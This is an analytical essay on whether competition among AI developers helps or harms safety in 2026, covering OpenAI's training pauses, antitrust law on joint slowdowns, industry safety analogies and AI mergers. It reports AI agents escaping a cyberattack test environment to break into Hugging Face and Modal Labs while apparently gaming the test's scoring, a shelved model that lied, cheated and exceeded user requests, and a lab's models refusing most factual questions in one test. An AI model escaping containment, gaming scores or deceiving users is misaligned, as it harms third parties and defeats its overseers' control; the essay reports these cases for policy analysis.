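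Rivals can also find each other's mistakes, since they have the expertise and a reason to look hard. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results. Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's general-purpose models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were more willing than Claude to help with misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more of them and made more mistakes. However, each company needed the other's cooperation to run these tests, and the models were already on the market.

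The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, grades developers on safety. In its December 2025 index, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Z.ai each received a D, and Alibaba a D−. Five months earlier, OpenAI had received a C, and DeepSeek and Z.ai had failed. Rising grades are consistent with a race to the top, but five months is a short time, and companies can gain points by publishing more about what they already do. The best-rated companies were also among the most successful commercially, perhaps because buyers reward safety or because rich companies can afford more of it.

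### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. It had reduced their safeguards for the test, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. AI agents escaped the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had told them to. They also broke into another company, Modal Labs. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 agents took part and that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

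OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which models used tools. Its wider monitoring now adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Rivalry may have contributed to the earlier gaps, but there is no direct evidence that it did. A company afraid of falling behind has a reason to avoid the extra computing, but so does a monopolist that doesn't expect an accident.

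Models from Anthropic and Meta also reached real organizations during tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). Anthropic's models had internet access by accident. The three competitors may have failed in similar ways because all of them were hurrying, or because nobody yet knew how to contain such capable models.

OpenAI itself revealed its agents' role on July 21, though this might have been hard to hide because the victims were other companies. METR then added important details, but it needed OpenAI's help to study the agents' reasoning. Konwinski's argument that outsiders correct mistakes therefore holds only in part. A similar failure that stayed inside a company's own network might never become public.

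### OpenAI's pauses and the model it shelved

The break-in led to an unusual series of delays.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI | Competitors |
|---|---|---|
| August 7 | Slows development of its Astra model because it may have "critical" hacking abilities | |
| August 14 | | Anthropic says its safeguards make a pause unnecessary |
| August 18 | Announces a two-week pause in some training and keeps its largest planned run on hold | |
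| September 1–3 | Releases Astra, with its strongest hacking abilities limited to trusted testers | Anthropic, Google and Meta update their leading models |
| September 20 – October 1 | Pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models | |
| September 28 | Confirms that it has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | |
| November 17 | Releases GPT-6.2 Astra | Anthropic and Google release new models at about the same time |

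The August pause applied to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI wrote that its new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. It ordered the September pause after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. In October it ended internet access during frontier training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*).

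OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was too deceptive and went beyond what users had asked for, according to Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI confirmed the decision only after the Wall Street Journal had reported it.

These delays were short. OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after it announced the slowdown. GPT-6.1 was due in October, so customers who wanted a better model than Astra waited about two and a half to seven extra weeks for GPT-6.2. They still had several new models to use. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) describes a company releasing models "at breakneck speed," including three in September.

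OpenAI had commercial reasons to hold back a model that lies to its users, because such a model is a bad product. The training pauses are better evidence of restraint, because customers rarely notice or reward careful training. But the first pause followed a very public failure, when regulators were watching and safety staff were leaving. It shows that a developer in a close race can slow down under outside pressure, but it is weaker evidence of whether one would do so unprompted.

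OpenAI's pause also did not make its closest competitor slow down. Anthropic said the measures in its 186-page report were enough, and two weeks later it released the models with fewer interventions. Anthropic may have been right about its safeguards, since the incident had exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, not Anthropic's. Race models differ on whether one developer's restraint leads others to hold back, and one case cannot settle the question.

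The Chinese developer Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up only about a sixth of the improvement, and K3.1 Pro is still the best open-weight model. The safety benefit may not last, because anyone who downloads the weights can train the model further.

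### Whether competitors gained

If restraint does serious commercial harm, OpenAI should have lost business to its competitors soon after the pauses. Ramp's spending records, which cover more than 70,000 American businesses, show little sign of this. In July, almost 44% of those businesses paid Anthropic and almost 40% paid OpenAI (Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів*). By October, after both pauses and the shelved release, the figures were 44.8% and 40.6%. SpaceXAI's gains that month may owe more to its low prices than to OpenAI's restraint.

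OpenAI gained on Anthropic by some measures. *OpenAI narrows gap as Anthropic's Fable 5 loses enterprise momentum* (Chang, 2026) describes August data that showed OpenAI catching up in business spending. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, found that in September each company received about half of what roughly 120,000 businesses spent on the two. Anthropic's share had been three-quarters at the start of the year. Most of these businesses were AI startups, and OpenAI had cut its prices over the summer.

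These figures suggest that a pause of a few weeks does not drive customers away, at least when the company keeps selling its existing models. But training delays take time to affect the market, and OpenAI's position was worse by December. Many developers disliked GPT-6.2, and OpenAI's revenue growth reportedly slowed afterward (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*). 凤凰网's *ChatGPT四岁了，OpenAI却迎来最糟糕的一年* (2026), citing the Financial Times and The Information, reports that OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026, 80% more than it forecast in January. OpenAI was also struggling to raise $20 billion just after Anthropic had raised more than $100 billion on the stock market.

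GPT-6.2 may have been weaker than it would have been because OpenAI held back its largest training run. If so, competitors did gain from OpenAI's caution, but later. However, OpenAI had also spent heavily for years, and Anthropic had overtaken it among Ramp's customers in May, before any of the pauses. Nobody outside the company can separate these causes. Fear of falling behind competitors could influence the next decision about a pause even if the first pauses did OpenAI very little harm.

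### A lawsuit and a refusal

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. If California wins, OpenAI will have to pay for some of the harm its testing caused others, which would reduce the safety externality. The case depends on identifiable victims and on OpenAI's public account of what happened, regardless of how many competitors OpenAI has. Other developers could conclude that it is safer to disclose less. A legal duty to report incidents would help prevent that.

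Congress has responded more slowly. A bill introduced in July, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to keep the ability to shut down or suspend their models, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested whether a developer can refuse a powerful customer that has other suppliers. Anthropic would not allow the military to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use it for any lawful purpose. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would declare the company a supply chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors as well. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day.

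Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. But in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation, made under a different law.

Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon because it had many other customers. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store soon afterward, and the company's revenue kept growing. But the Pentagon could still get AI elsewhere. OpenAI said its agreement with the Pentagon ruled out the uses Anthropic had refused to allow, which would mean Anthropic's limits had partly survived. Critics doubted that the wording was strict enough, and OpenAI amended it within days.

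Because there were several developers, neither the government nor Anthropic had to accept the other's conditions. With only one developer, one side would probably have had to give way. The Pentagon had already threatened to compel Anthropic to cooperate under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry. It would have had a stronger reason to do so if no other company could have supplied a similar model.

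### Few companies, and mostly their own accounts

This evidence comes from about five American companies and a few Chinese ones, all of which faced strong rivals throughout 2026. No similar company developed frontier models without competition, so there is nothing to compare them with.

The nearest substitute for a developer without close rivals is OpenAI in March 2023, when it released GPT-4 and was well ahead of everyone else. It had spent six months making the model safer. Now it has close rivals and tests models for less time. This is consistent with competition shortening testing, but OpenAI also releases models much more often now, each usually a smaller change from the last, and has better automated tests. It might have shortened its testing for these reasons even without rivals.

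Most of the evidence comes from the companies, which decide what to publish about their policies, pauses and failures. Their leaders also tend to make arguments that suit their businesses, though those arguments could still be correct. Amodei's version of the race to the top works best when Anthropic is winning. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published when the company was struggling to keep up, praises competition because it "gives people choice" and helps to prevent a concentration of power.

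Two of the most useful facts about 2026 came from outsiders. METR worked out how many agents had joined the attack, and the Wall Street Journal broke the news about GPT-6.1. Anthropic's stock market listing may add to what outsiders can learn, because the law punishes listed companies for misleading investors. But investors mostly want to know about risks to the company, and a regulator would have to ask about risks to everyone else. The regulator could start by requiring every developer to report how many days it tested each model, how much of its training it monitored, and how often a model got out of a test environment.

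## Agreements among rivals to slow down or share safety work

When OpenAI paused some of its training, its closest competitors kept releasing models, so the pause did little to slow frontier development. If all the leading developers slowed down together, none would fall behind the others, and customers would still have several independent suppliers. But antitrust law is strictest about agreements between direct competitors, known as horizontal agreements, and an agreement to hold back new products is one of the hardest to defend. Companies can share information about threats with much less legal risk, but this does much less to end a race between them.

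### The proposals of 2026

Anthropic raised the idea of a joint pause before the Hugging Face break-in, in an essay from its research institute about AI systems that could design their own successors. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) discusses the essay, in which Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It thought a credible pause would need labs in several countries, an agreed trigger, conditions for lifting the pause, and someone to settle disputes.

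The employees who signed the July petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development, so that the option would exist. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta also signed. John Schulman, chief scientist of the startup Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing these tools without waiting for the government.

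By September, Amodei thought it was time to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors. The Hugging Face break-in also worried him, because a more capable group of agents that behaved just as badly might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. This forecast is his personal judgment, and others in the industry could reasonably expect the danger later.

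He proposed three steps. Each company would let outside evaluators work inside it, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He did not want to stop training. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

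A year or two is longer than the American companies' lead, since the best open-weight Chinese models are only three to ten months behind. An agreement among American companies alone might let Chinese developers catch up before it ended. Amodei proposes seeking cooperation with China while continuing to restrict its access to advanced chips.

*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that Altman supported the essay and said two days later that OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of policy, said that the company had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted the government to mediate such cooperation, or at least make it possible,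 through a standards body or waivers. Lehane did not expect to need a waiver.

The two companies may have been talking about different things. Lehane compared the work to airlines sharing safety information, which is fairly easy to defend. Amodei also wanted limits on speed, which are harder to defend.

In his November essay, Amodei put those limits into an outline for legislation. The law would require risk assessments, tests and audits, and evaluators inside each company. It would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and control the pace of frontier development more generally. Such a law would set a common rule, so companies could follow it without making agreements with their competitors.

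### The White House accord of September 29

Two weeks after Lehane's announcement, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta signed a public commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with President Trump, Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

The accord is two pages long. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that developers of frontier models should have:

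1. Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behavior during training and use, including whether it breaks into computer systems on its own.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An external auditor or evaluator who checks them independently.
4. A committee of independent board members who receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord states that it may eventually make sense to turn these measures into law, but it creates no legal duties or penalties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

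A company could therefore break the accord and lose only some of its reputation, and outsiders might not notice. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who may act as an auditor or what independence requires. A developer could hire the firm that designed its controls to audit them, or ask for an audit that leaves out the largest risks. Desai runs a company that sells such audits, so she has a commercial interest in stricter rules, but the example of New York's emissions garages suggests that her concern is reasonable.

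The accord also sets no limit on speed, so it doesn't change the race in Gan's model. The president's signature doesn't protect the companies from antitrust suits when they meet, because only Congress can grant that kind of immunity. In 1940 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defense from oil companies, which had argued that federal officials knew of and approved their scheme to support gasoline prices.

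### How the Sherman Act applies to a slowdown

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, forbids agreements that restrain trade, so a developer that decides alone to delay a model has not broken Section 1, even if it hopes others will follow. But an agreement doesn't have to be written down or secret. A jury can infer one from what the companies said and did.

Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The companies can then show that it also helps competition, for example by making a new product possible. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the companies could have achieved the same benefit with less harm.

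Some agreements are so likely to be harmful that courts condemn them "per se," without considering any justification. The best-known example is price-fixing, and agreements to restrict output are treated the same way because they have much the same effect. If all the bakers in a town agree to bake less bread, they can charge more for each loaf without discussing prices. Felstead explains that a joint pause would look to a court like an agreement to restrict output. Competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products that customers want, and each could keep charging for its old model without fear that a rival would release a better one.

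The companies would say that their purpose was safety. The Supreme Court rejected this kind of defense in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred engineers from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to careless work and dangerous buildings. The Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act." Congress had decided that competition is good for the public, and a court could not make an exception because an industry believed that competition made its products dangerous.

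The decision is a serious obstacle for AI developers, because the race-to-the-bottom argument is that competition makes a product dangerous. But an engineer's client could ask for better work and pay for it, whereas most possible victims of an AI disaster are not customers and have no contract to negotiate. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic for this reason, especially if the companies paused only after a model had failed a test, but few company lawyers would want to rely on that.

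Losing an antitrust suit would be expensive. Suppose, for illustration, that four developers have 10 million subscribers between them, and a court finds that their agreed slowdown made each subscription worth $2 a month less for a year. The harm is $240 million. Antitrust law triples that to $720 million, and the plaintiffs can collect the whole amount from any one of the four. State attorneys general can also sue, regardless of the federal government's position on the agreement. Executives can go to prison in the worst cases.

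### Research ventures and review letters

Congress has reduced the antitrust risk of some kinds of cooperation. The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, widened in 1993, covers companies that do research together. Courts must judge these ventures by the rule of reason. If the companies notify the government within 90 days of starting, successful plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses instead of three times that amount, which would cut the hypothetical damages from $720 million to $240 million.

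This would suit a joint laboratory that studied how to detect deception in AI models, but not a slowdown, because a limit on how fast each member improves its own models would restrict its research outside the venture. The act covers such restrictions only where they are necessary to protect secrets the members have shared with the venture.

Companies can also ask the Justice Department to state in a business review letter whether it currently intends to sue over a planned arrangement. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) gives similar advisory opinions. These letters are useful because the companies must describe their plan in detail and the department publishes its answer. But customers and states can still sue, and the department can later decide to sue too.

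General guidance would help more companies at once. In December 2024, the two agencies withdrew their 24-year-old guidelines on cooperation between competitors. In March 2026, Lawfare published proposals for new guidance that would apply the rule of reason to good-faith safety research. The agencies have since opened a public inquiry into replacing the guidelines, and Felstead notes that several submissions asked for the new ones to cover AI safety.

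Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves AI companies more room for joint safety work than the debate about antitrust waivers suggests. That seems right for most safety work, but not for agreements to slow development.

### Threat data, a testing standard and a speed limit

Sharing threat data is the easiest case. A developer that discovers criminals using a trick to get past its safeguards can warn the others without revealing its prices or plans, and each company still decides for itself what to do. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity information was unlikely to raise antitrust problems, and a 2015 law protected it more firmly. However, that law needs regular renewal, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that in February 2026 Congress extended it only until the end of September.

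A law about hacking also does not fit some AI threats, such as distillation, in which a company trains a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. If the leading developers exchanged lists of suspected distillers and all refused to serve them, a court might treat this as a group boycott, even if the suspicions were correct. The developers could reduce this risk by sharing evidence and letting each company decide whom to serve.

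A common testing standard is usually legal and can improve competition. Buyers cannot easily judge how safe a model is, so a shared test would help them compare models and choose safer ones. This answers the problem of *Professional Engineers*, because the companies would be defending the standard as a way to help competition rather than as protection from competition.

Companies may write a safety standard to exclude a rival. In the early 1980s a maker of plastic pipe for electrical wiring asked a fire safety association to approve its product. Makers of steel pipe, who said that burning plastic was dangerous, paid to bring 230 new members to the association's annual meeting, and the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. In 1988 the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against one of the steel companies because people with a financial interest had packed the vote. An AI testing body would need members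 from outside the leading companies, and its tests should measure what a model does without requiring a particular way of building it.

A testing standard can turn into a slowdown if companies also agree not to release a model that fails. It then matters a great deal who makes the promise and to whom. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have designed a scheme in which one developer's failed test leads the others to pause work on similar models. Felstead compares the legal risks of several versions:

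| Version | What the companies promise | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Nothing; each decides for itself, under public pressure | Low |
| Shared auditor | Each signs its own contract with the same auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | Moderate, because one company's failure still holds back the others |
| Formal agreement | They promise each other to pause | High, because a court might condemn it per se |

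The features that make a pause reliable, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating, are also the best evidence of an illegal agreement. A vague understanding would be legally safer, but it would probably collapse as soon as one company suspected another of cheating. Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests a partial solution, since two firms can sometimes pace themselves without a contract if each can see what the other is doing. Evaluators who publish what they find at each developer could provide that information without an agreement between the developers. But if the companies used the evaluators to pass each other detailed plans, they would create the same legal problem.

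A joint cap on development speed could do the most good, but it is the hardest agreement to defend legally. It would slow good models as well as dangerous ones, and the companies could not easily argue that it helped customers. They might also choose a cap that is still too fast for everyone else.

A law setting the cap would reduce both problems. Obeying a legal duty is not a conspiracy, as Felstead says, and Congress could take the public's losses into account. Companies may also lobby for such a law together, because the Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying since 1961, even for laws that would reduce competition. OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits of only the top developers. It also supports a proposal from Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar that would reportedly let the Commerce Secretary send government auditors to test models. Neither is known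 to include a cap on speed. Thune, the majority leader, said in September that passing anything soon would be difficult.

### Buist v. Anthropic

On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the rivals agreed to improve their products more slowly, and that this made subscriptions less valuable. They want triple damages, a court order and a jury trial.

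Stan reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on what executives said in public. It contains no leaked documents. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer, Altman's reply as an acceptance and Lehane's remarks as confirmation. They argue that Amodei's comments about a waiver show the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. They also do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

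Even a public offer can be a legal problem. In 2004 the head of Valassis, a newspaper coupon printer, told investors on a conference call that the company would raise its prices if its only rival went along. The FTC treated this as an invitation to collude, and Valassis settled in 2006. Valassis had named a price, though, while Amodei was asking for government help with a plan that had not yet been worked out in detail.

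The plaintiffs may find it hard to show that the companies agreed on anything specific. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), telephone customers accused the former Bell companies of agreeing to stay out of each other's territories. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because each company might have had its own reasons to stay in its territory. AI developers could likewise say that they each had their own reasons to be more careful after the summer's accidents. It is also unclear what the subscribers lost, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released new leading models within about two months of the complaint.

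Even if the suit fails, a company's lawyers could respond to it by telling executives to stop discussing safety with competitors, including in ways that are clearly legal. They might also tell executives to say less in public, which would leave outsiders knowing less about what the companies are doing together.

### The Banks–Schiff bill and its critics

In July, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill to exempt some cooperation on AI security from antitrust law. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) presents the bill mainly as a defense against Chinese espionage and distillation, but the bill would also allow some coordinated delays. Representative Bob Latta, who leads the House version with George Whitesides, had proposed similar wording in June in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment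 to Rules Committee Print 119–33*.

The exemption is fairly narrow. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before any coordinated action and prove in court that they qualified. Under the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026), they would still be liable for fixing prices, dividing markets, organizing boycotts or acting in bad faith. A court could also stop cooperation that harmed competition or made AI less secure. The exemption would probably cover a decision by several companies to hold back models with a newly discovered ability to attack power grids. A permanent limit on the industry's speed would be much harder to fit into a bill about particular security risks.

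Google and the safety group Encode AI support the bill. Just Security published an argument for it on the grounds that legal uncertainty discourages useful cooperation to counter both theft and the pressure to release models too soon. PolicyRisk's bill tracker, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, lists the bill as introduced. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense bill at one stage of this year's negotiations.

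The Trump administration is skeptical of an antitrust exemption for AI companies. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, said in September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He worried that regulation would keep new competitors out while the exemption let the existing ones cooperate. Attorney General Todd Blanche declined to prejudge the matter. By October the administration was calling the request "moat-digging," according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The president has encouraged the companies to meet and set standards, but his officials oppose the legal protection that some of the companies want.

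Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, called the leading developers "a cartel by another name" that uses fear to dictate terms to everyone else. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse.

Gomez competes with these companies, so he has an interest in the outcome too. His charge is more convincing about standards than about a slowdown. If the leaders agreed to improve their models more slowly, Cohere would have more time to catch up, and the leaders' customers would lose the most. But a standard that required expensive audits would burden a small company much more than Google. AT&T similarly claimed that rivals' telephones would harm its network, and mostly could not prove it. Lawmakers could reduce the burden on small companies by applying the strictest rules only to the most capable models, as the FRONTIER Act reportedly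 would.

For *AI & Antitrust* (November 17, 2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of experts whether competing AI firms need special protection from antitrust law to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. The most common answer was that they don't, but that guidance from the antitrust agencies would help. One expert, who wanted "prompt (!)" replies to requests for business review letters, warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another favored regulation because the developers' own incentives would not keep the public safe.

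The Chamber does not give the number or names of the experts, so the survey is useful mainly for its arguments. One expert objected that weighing safety against lost competition may be illegal after *Professional Engineers*, and that the agencies lack the expertise to do it. If that is right, guidance could confirm that threat sharing and testing standards are legal, but it could not make an agreement to slow development legally safe.

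### Safety data from competing airlines

Lehane's airline comparison suits information sharing well. Since 2007, U.S. airlines have sent flight data and pilots' confidential reports to an FAA-sponsored program. MITRE, a nonprofit, holds the data and removes the airlines' names. An airline can compare itself with the industry average but cannot look up a particular competitor. The FAA generally does not punish pilots for honest mistakes they report, because otherwise they would stop reporting them.

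A related group of airlines, manufacturers, unions and officials has used accident and incident data to choose safety improvements since the late 1990s. The FAA says the risk of dying on an American commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. Better equipment and training would have produced some of this improvement anyway. But the airlines shared information even though they competed fiercely for passengers throughout.

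AI developers could copy much of the airline industry's system for sharing safety reports. A neutral organization could collect reports of agents escaping from test environments, remove the companies' names and look for common causes. Keeping reports anonymous would be harder with five developers than with dozens of airlines. Details of a failure might also reveal how a company trains its models, while an airline's report about a confusing runway reveals almost nothing of commercial value.

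Collecting data is not enough if nobody acts on it. In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators then found records of 15,214 occasions in about three years when airliners and helicopters had come close to each other near the airport, including 85 when they had come very close. The FAA had the data but had not moved the helicopter route.

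### The nuclear industry's own inspectors

American nuclear operators went further than the airlines after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979. By the end of the year they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sets standards and sends experienced staff from other plants to inspect each one. Every commercial reactor operator belongs to it. The institute grades the plants in confidence, but the heads of the companies hear one another's results. A poor grade can raise a plant's insurance premiums.

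The operators had a strong reason to care about each other's mistakes, because another meltdown anywhere could have closed all their plants. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees argues that this shared fate made peer pressure effective. Emergency shutdowns per reactor fell from about seven in 1980 to fewer than two a year by the early 1990s. The federal regulator also became stricter after Three Mile Island, so the institute deserves only part of the credit.

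At Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the institute's peer pressure worked much better once the regulator had closed the plant. The institute's inspectors had complained about the plant to its owner, Philadelphia Electric, for years with little result. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut it down because operators had been sleeping in the control room. The institute then told the company's board that its managers were still not solving the problem, and the top executives soon left.

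An accident at one AI company can also hurt the others. Amodei wants every frontier developer to act as if the Hugging Face break-in had happened to it, and a worse accident could bring strict regulation for all of them. But the nuclear operators were local monopolies in 1979, so they lost no customers by helping another plant. Encouragingly, Hausman's results suggest that safety did not get worse when many reactors later began to sell power in competitive markets. Another difference is that the institute never asked its members to produce less. Safer plants sold more electricity because they had fewer shutdowns, but an AI developer that slowed down would have less to sell.

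Secrecy is another weakness of this model. INPO keeps its grades private so that operators will be honest, but the federal regulator can see much of its work. Without such a regulator, an AI version could let companies learn about each other's dangerous failures without the public finding out.

### The carmakers who agreed not to compete on smog

The American car industry is the main cautionary example. In the 1950s, scientists traced much of Los Angeles' smog to car exhaust. The carmakers responded by starting a joint research program and agreeing in 1955 to share their pollution-control patents for free. This looked responsible, and people would probably praise an AI company that shared its safety research this way.

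In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers and their trade association. It alleged that they had used the program to keep any company from introducing pollution controls before the others. According to the complaint, they had agreed on when to install devices and had told California that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 model year. In 1964 California approved four devices from independent manufacturers, which made controls compulsory on 1966 models. The carmakers then found that they could meet the earlier date with their own devices.

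The companies settled in the fall of 1969 without admitting wrongdoing. They promised not to agree on delays and had to license the patents to outsiders. Because there was no trial, no court decided how much of the delay was deliberate. But the 1964 episode is strong evidence that they could have moved faster, and it came to light because independent manufacturers had a reason to prove the companies wrong.

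European carmakers later did something similar. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, although all three had the technology to do so. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the agreement.

The companies in the smog case delayed a safety feature, whereas AI developers propose to delay dangerous capabilities, so the case does not show that an AI slowdown would be harmful. The danger is greater for shared safety work, because developers that all agree on one set of tests may also quietly agree to do no more, which would stop the race to the top that Amodei describes. An agreement should therefore set a minimum for safety and leave every company free to exceed it, advertise that it has done so, and publish research showing that the minimum is too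 low. A business review letter could state these conditions and expire after a year or two, so that the companies would have to show what the cooperation had achieved before continuing.

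## Mergers of AI developers and a single national project

Antitrust law makes it risky for rivals to agree to slow down, but a single company can set its own pace. Two developers could therefore merge and slow down without breaking the Sherman Act, if the government allowed the merger. No two leading developers have completed such a merger. The deals that went through mostly helped a company catch up with its rivals, so they probably added to the pressure to race.

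### The deals up to December 2026

| Deal | Date | What it combined | Independent frontier developers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Brain and DeepMind | April 2023 | Two laboratories with the same owner | None |
| Microsoft and Inflection | March 2024 | A large company and most of a start-up's staff | Arguably one |
| SpaceX and xAI | February 2026 | A rocket company and an AI developer | None |
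| SpaceX and Cursor | August 2026 | An AI developer and a coding tool | None |
| SpaceX and Tesla | Talks ended December 2026 | An AI developer and a maker of cars and robots | None |

Google had owned DeepMind, a London laboratory, since 2014 but ran it separately from its in-house research group, Brain. Alba and Love (2023) describe the decision to combine them as an attempt to avoid falling behind in the AI race. Google DeepMind (2023) promised faster progress and said it would develop more capable systems "safely and responsibly." The merger put Google's two groups under one research leadership but did not remove a competitor.

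In a hiring deal, a large company recruits a start-up's leaders and researchers and pays to license its technology without buying the company. Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff this way and reportedly paid about $650 million. Inflection had just released a model that it said came close to GPT-4, and it was one of seven companies that made voluntary safety commitments at the White House in 2023. After the deal it turned to selling AI services to businesses, so its promises about frontier models no longer mattered much. Google made a similar deal with Character.AI in August 2024, and Character.AI then relied more on other companies' models.

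SpaceX's takeover of xAI joined two companies that already had Elon Musk as chief executive (Fortune, 2026). It gave xAI, which was struggling, access to much more money. This likely makes xAI a stronger competitor, as the headline of Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Merger Poses Bigger Threat to OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) suggests.

SpaceX then bought Cursor for $60 billion in stock. WTOP's *SpaceX buys AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion* (2026) presents this deal, too, as an attempt to gain an advantage over Anthropic and OpenAI. Cursor lacked the computing power to train the models it wanted, and SpaceX had plenty. *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the two companies trained Grok 4.6 together before the deal closed. Artificial Analysis ranked that model level with OpenAI's in August, so the partnership seems to have brought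 another company to the frontier.

The purchase could also hurt SpaceX's rivals, because Cursor gives its customers access to models from several developers. The companies have not disclosed whether Cursor will keep offering the same access to those models, Nordqvist reports. In its announcement, Cursor named no new leaders and made no product commitments beyond Grok 4.6, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal*.

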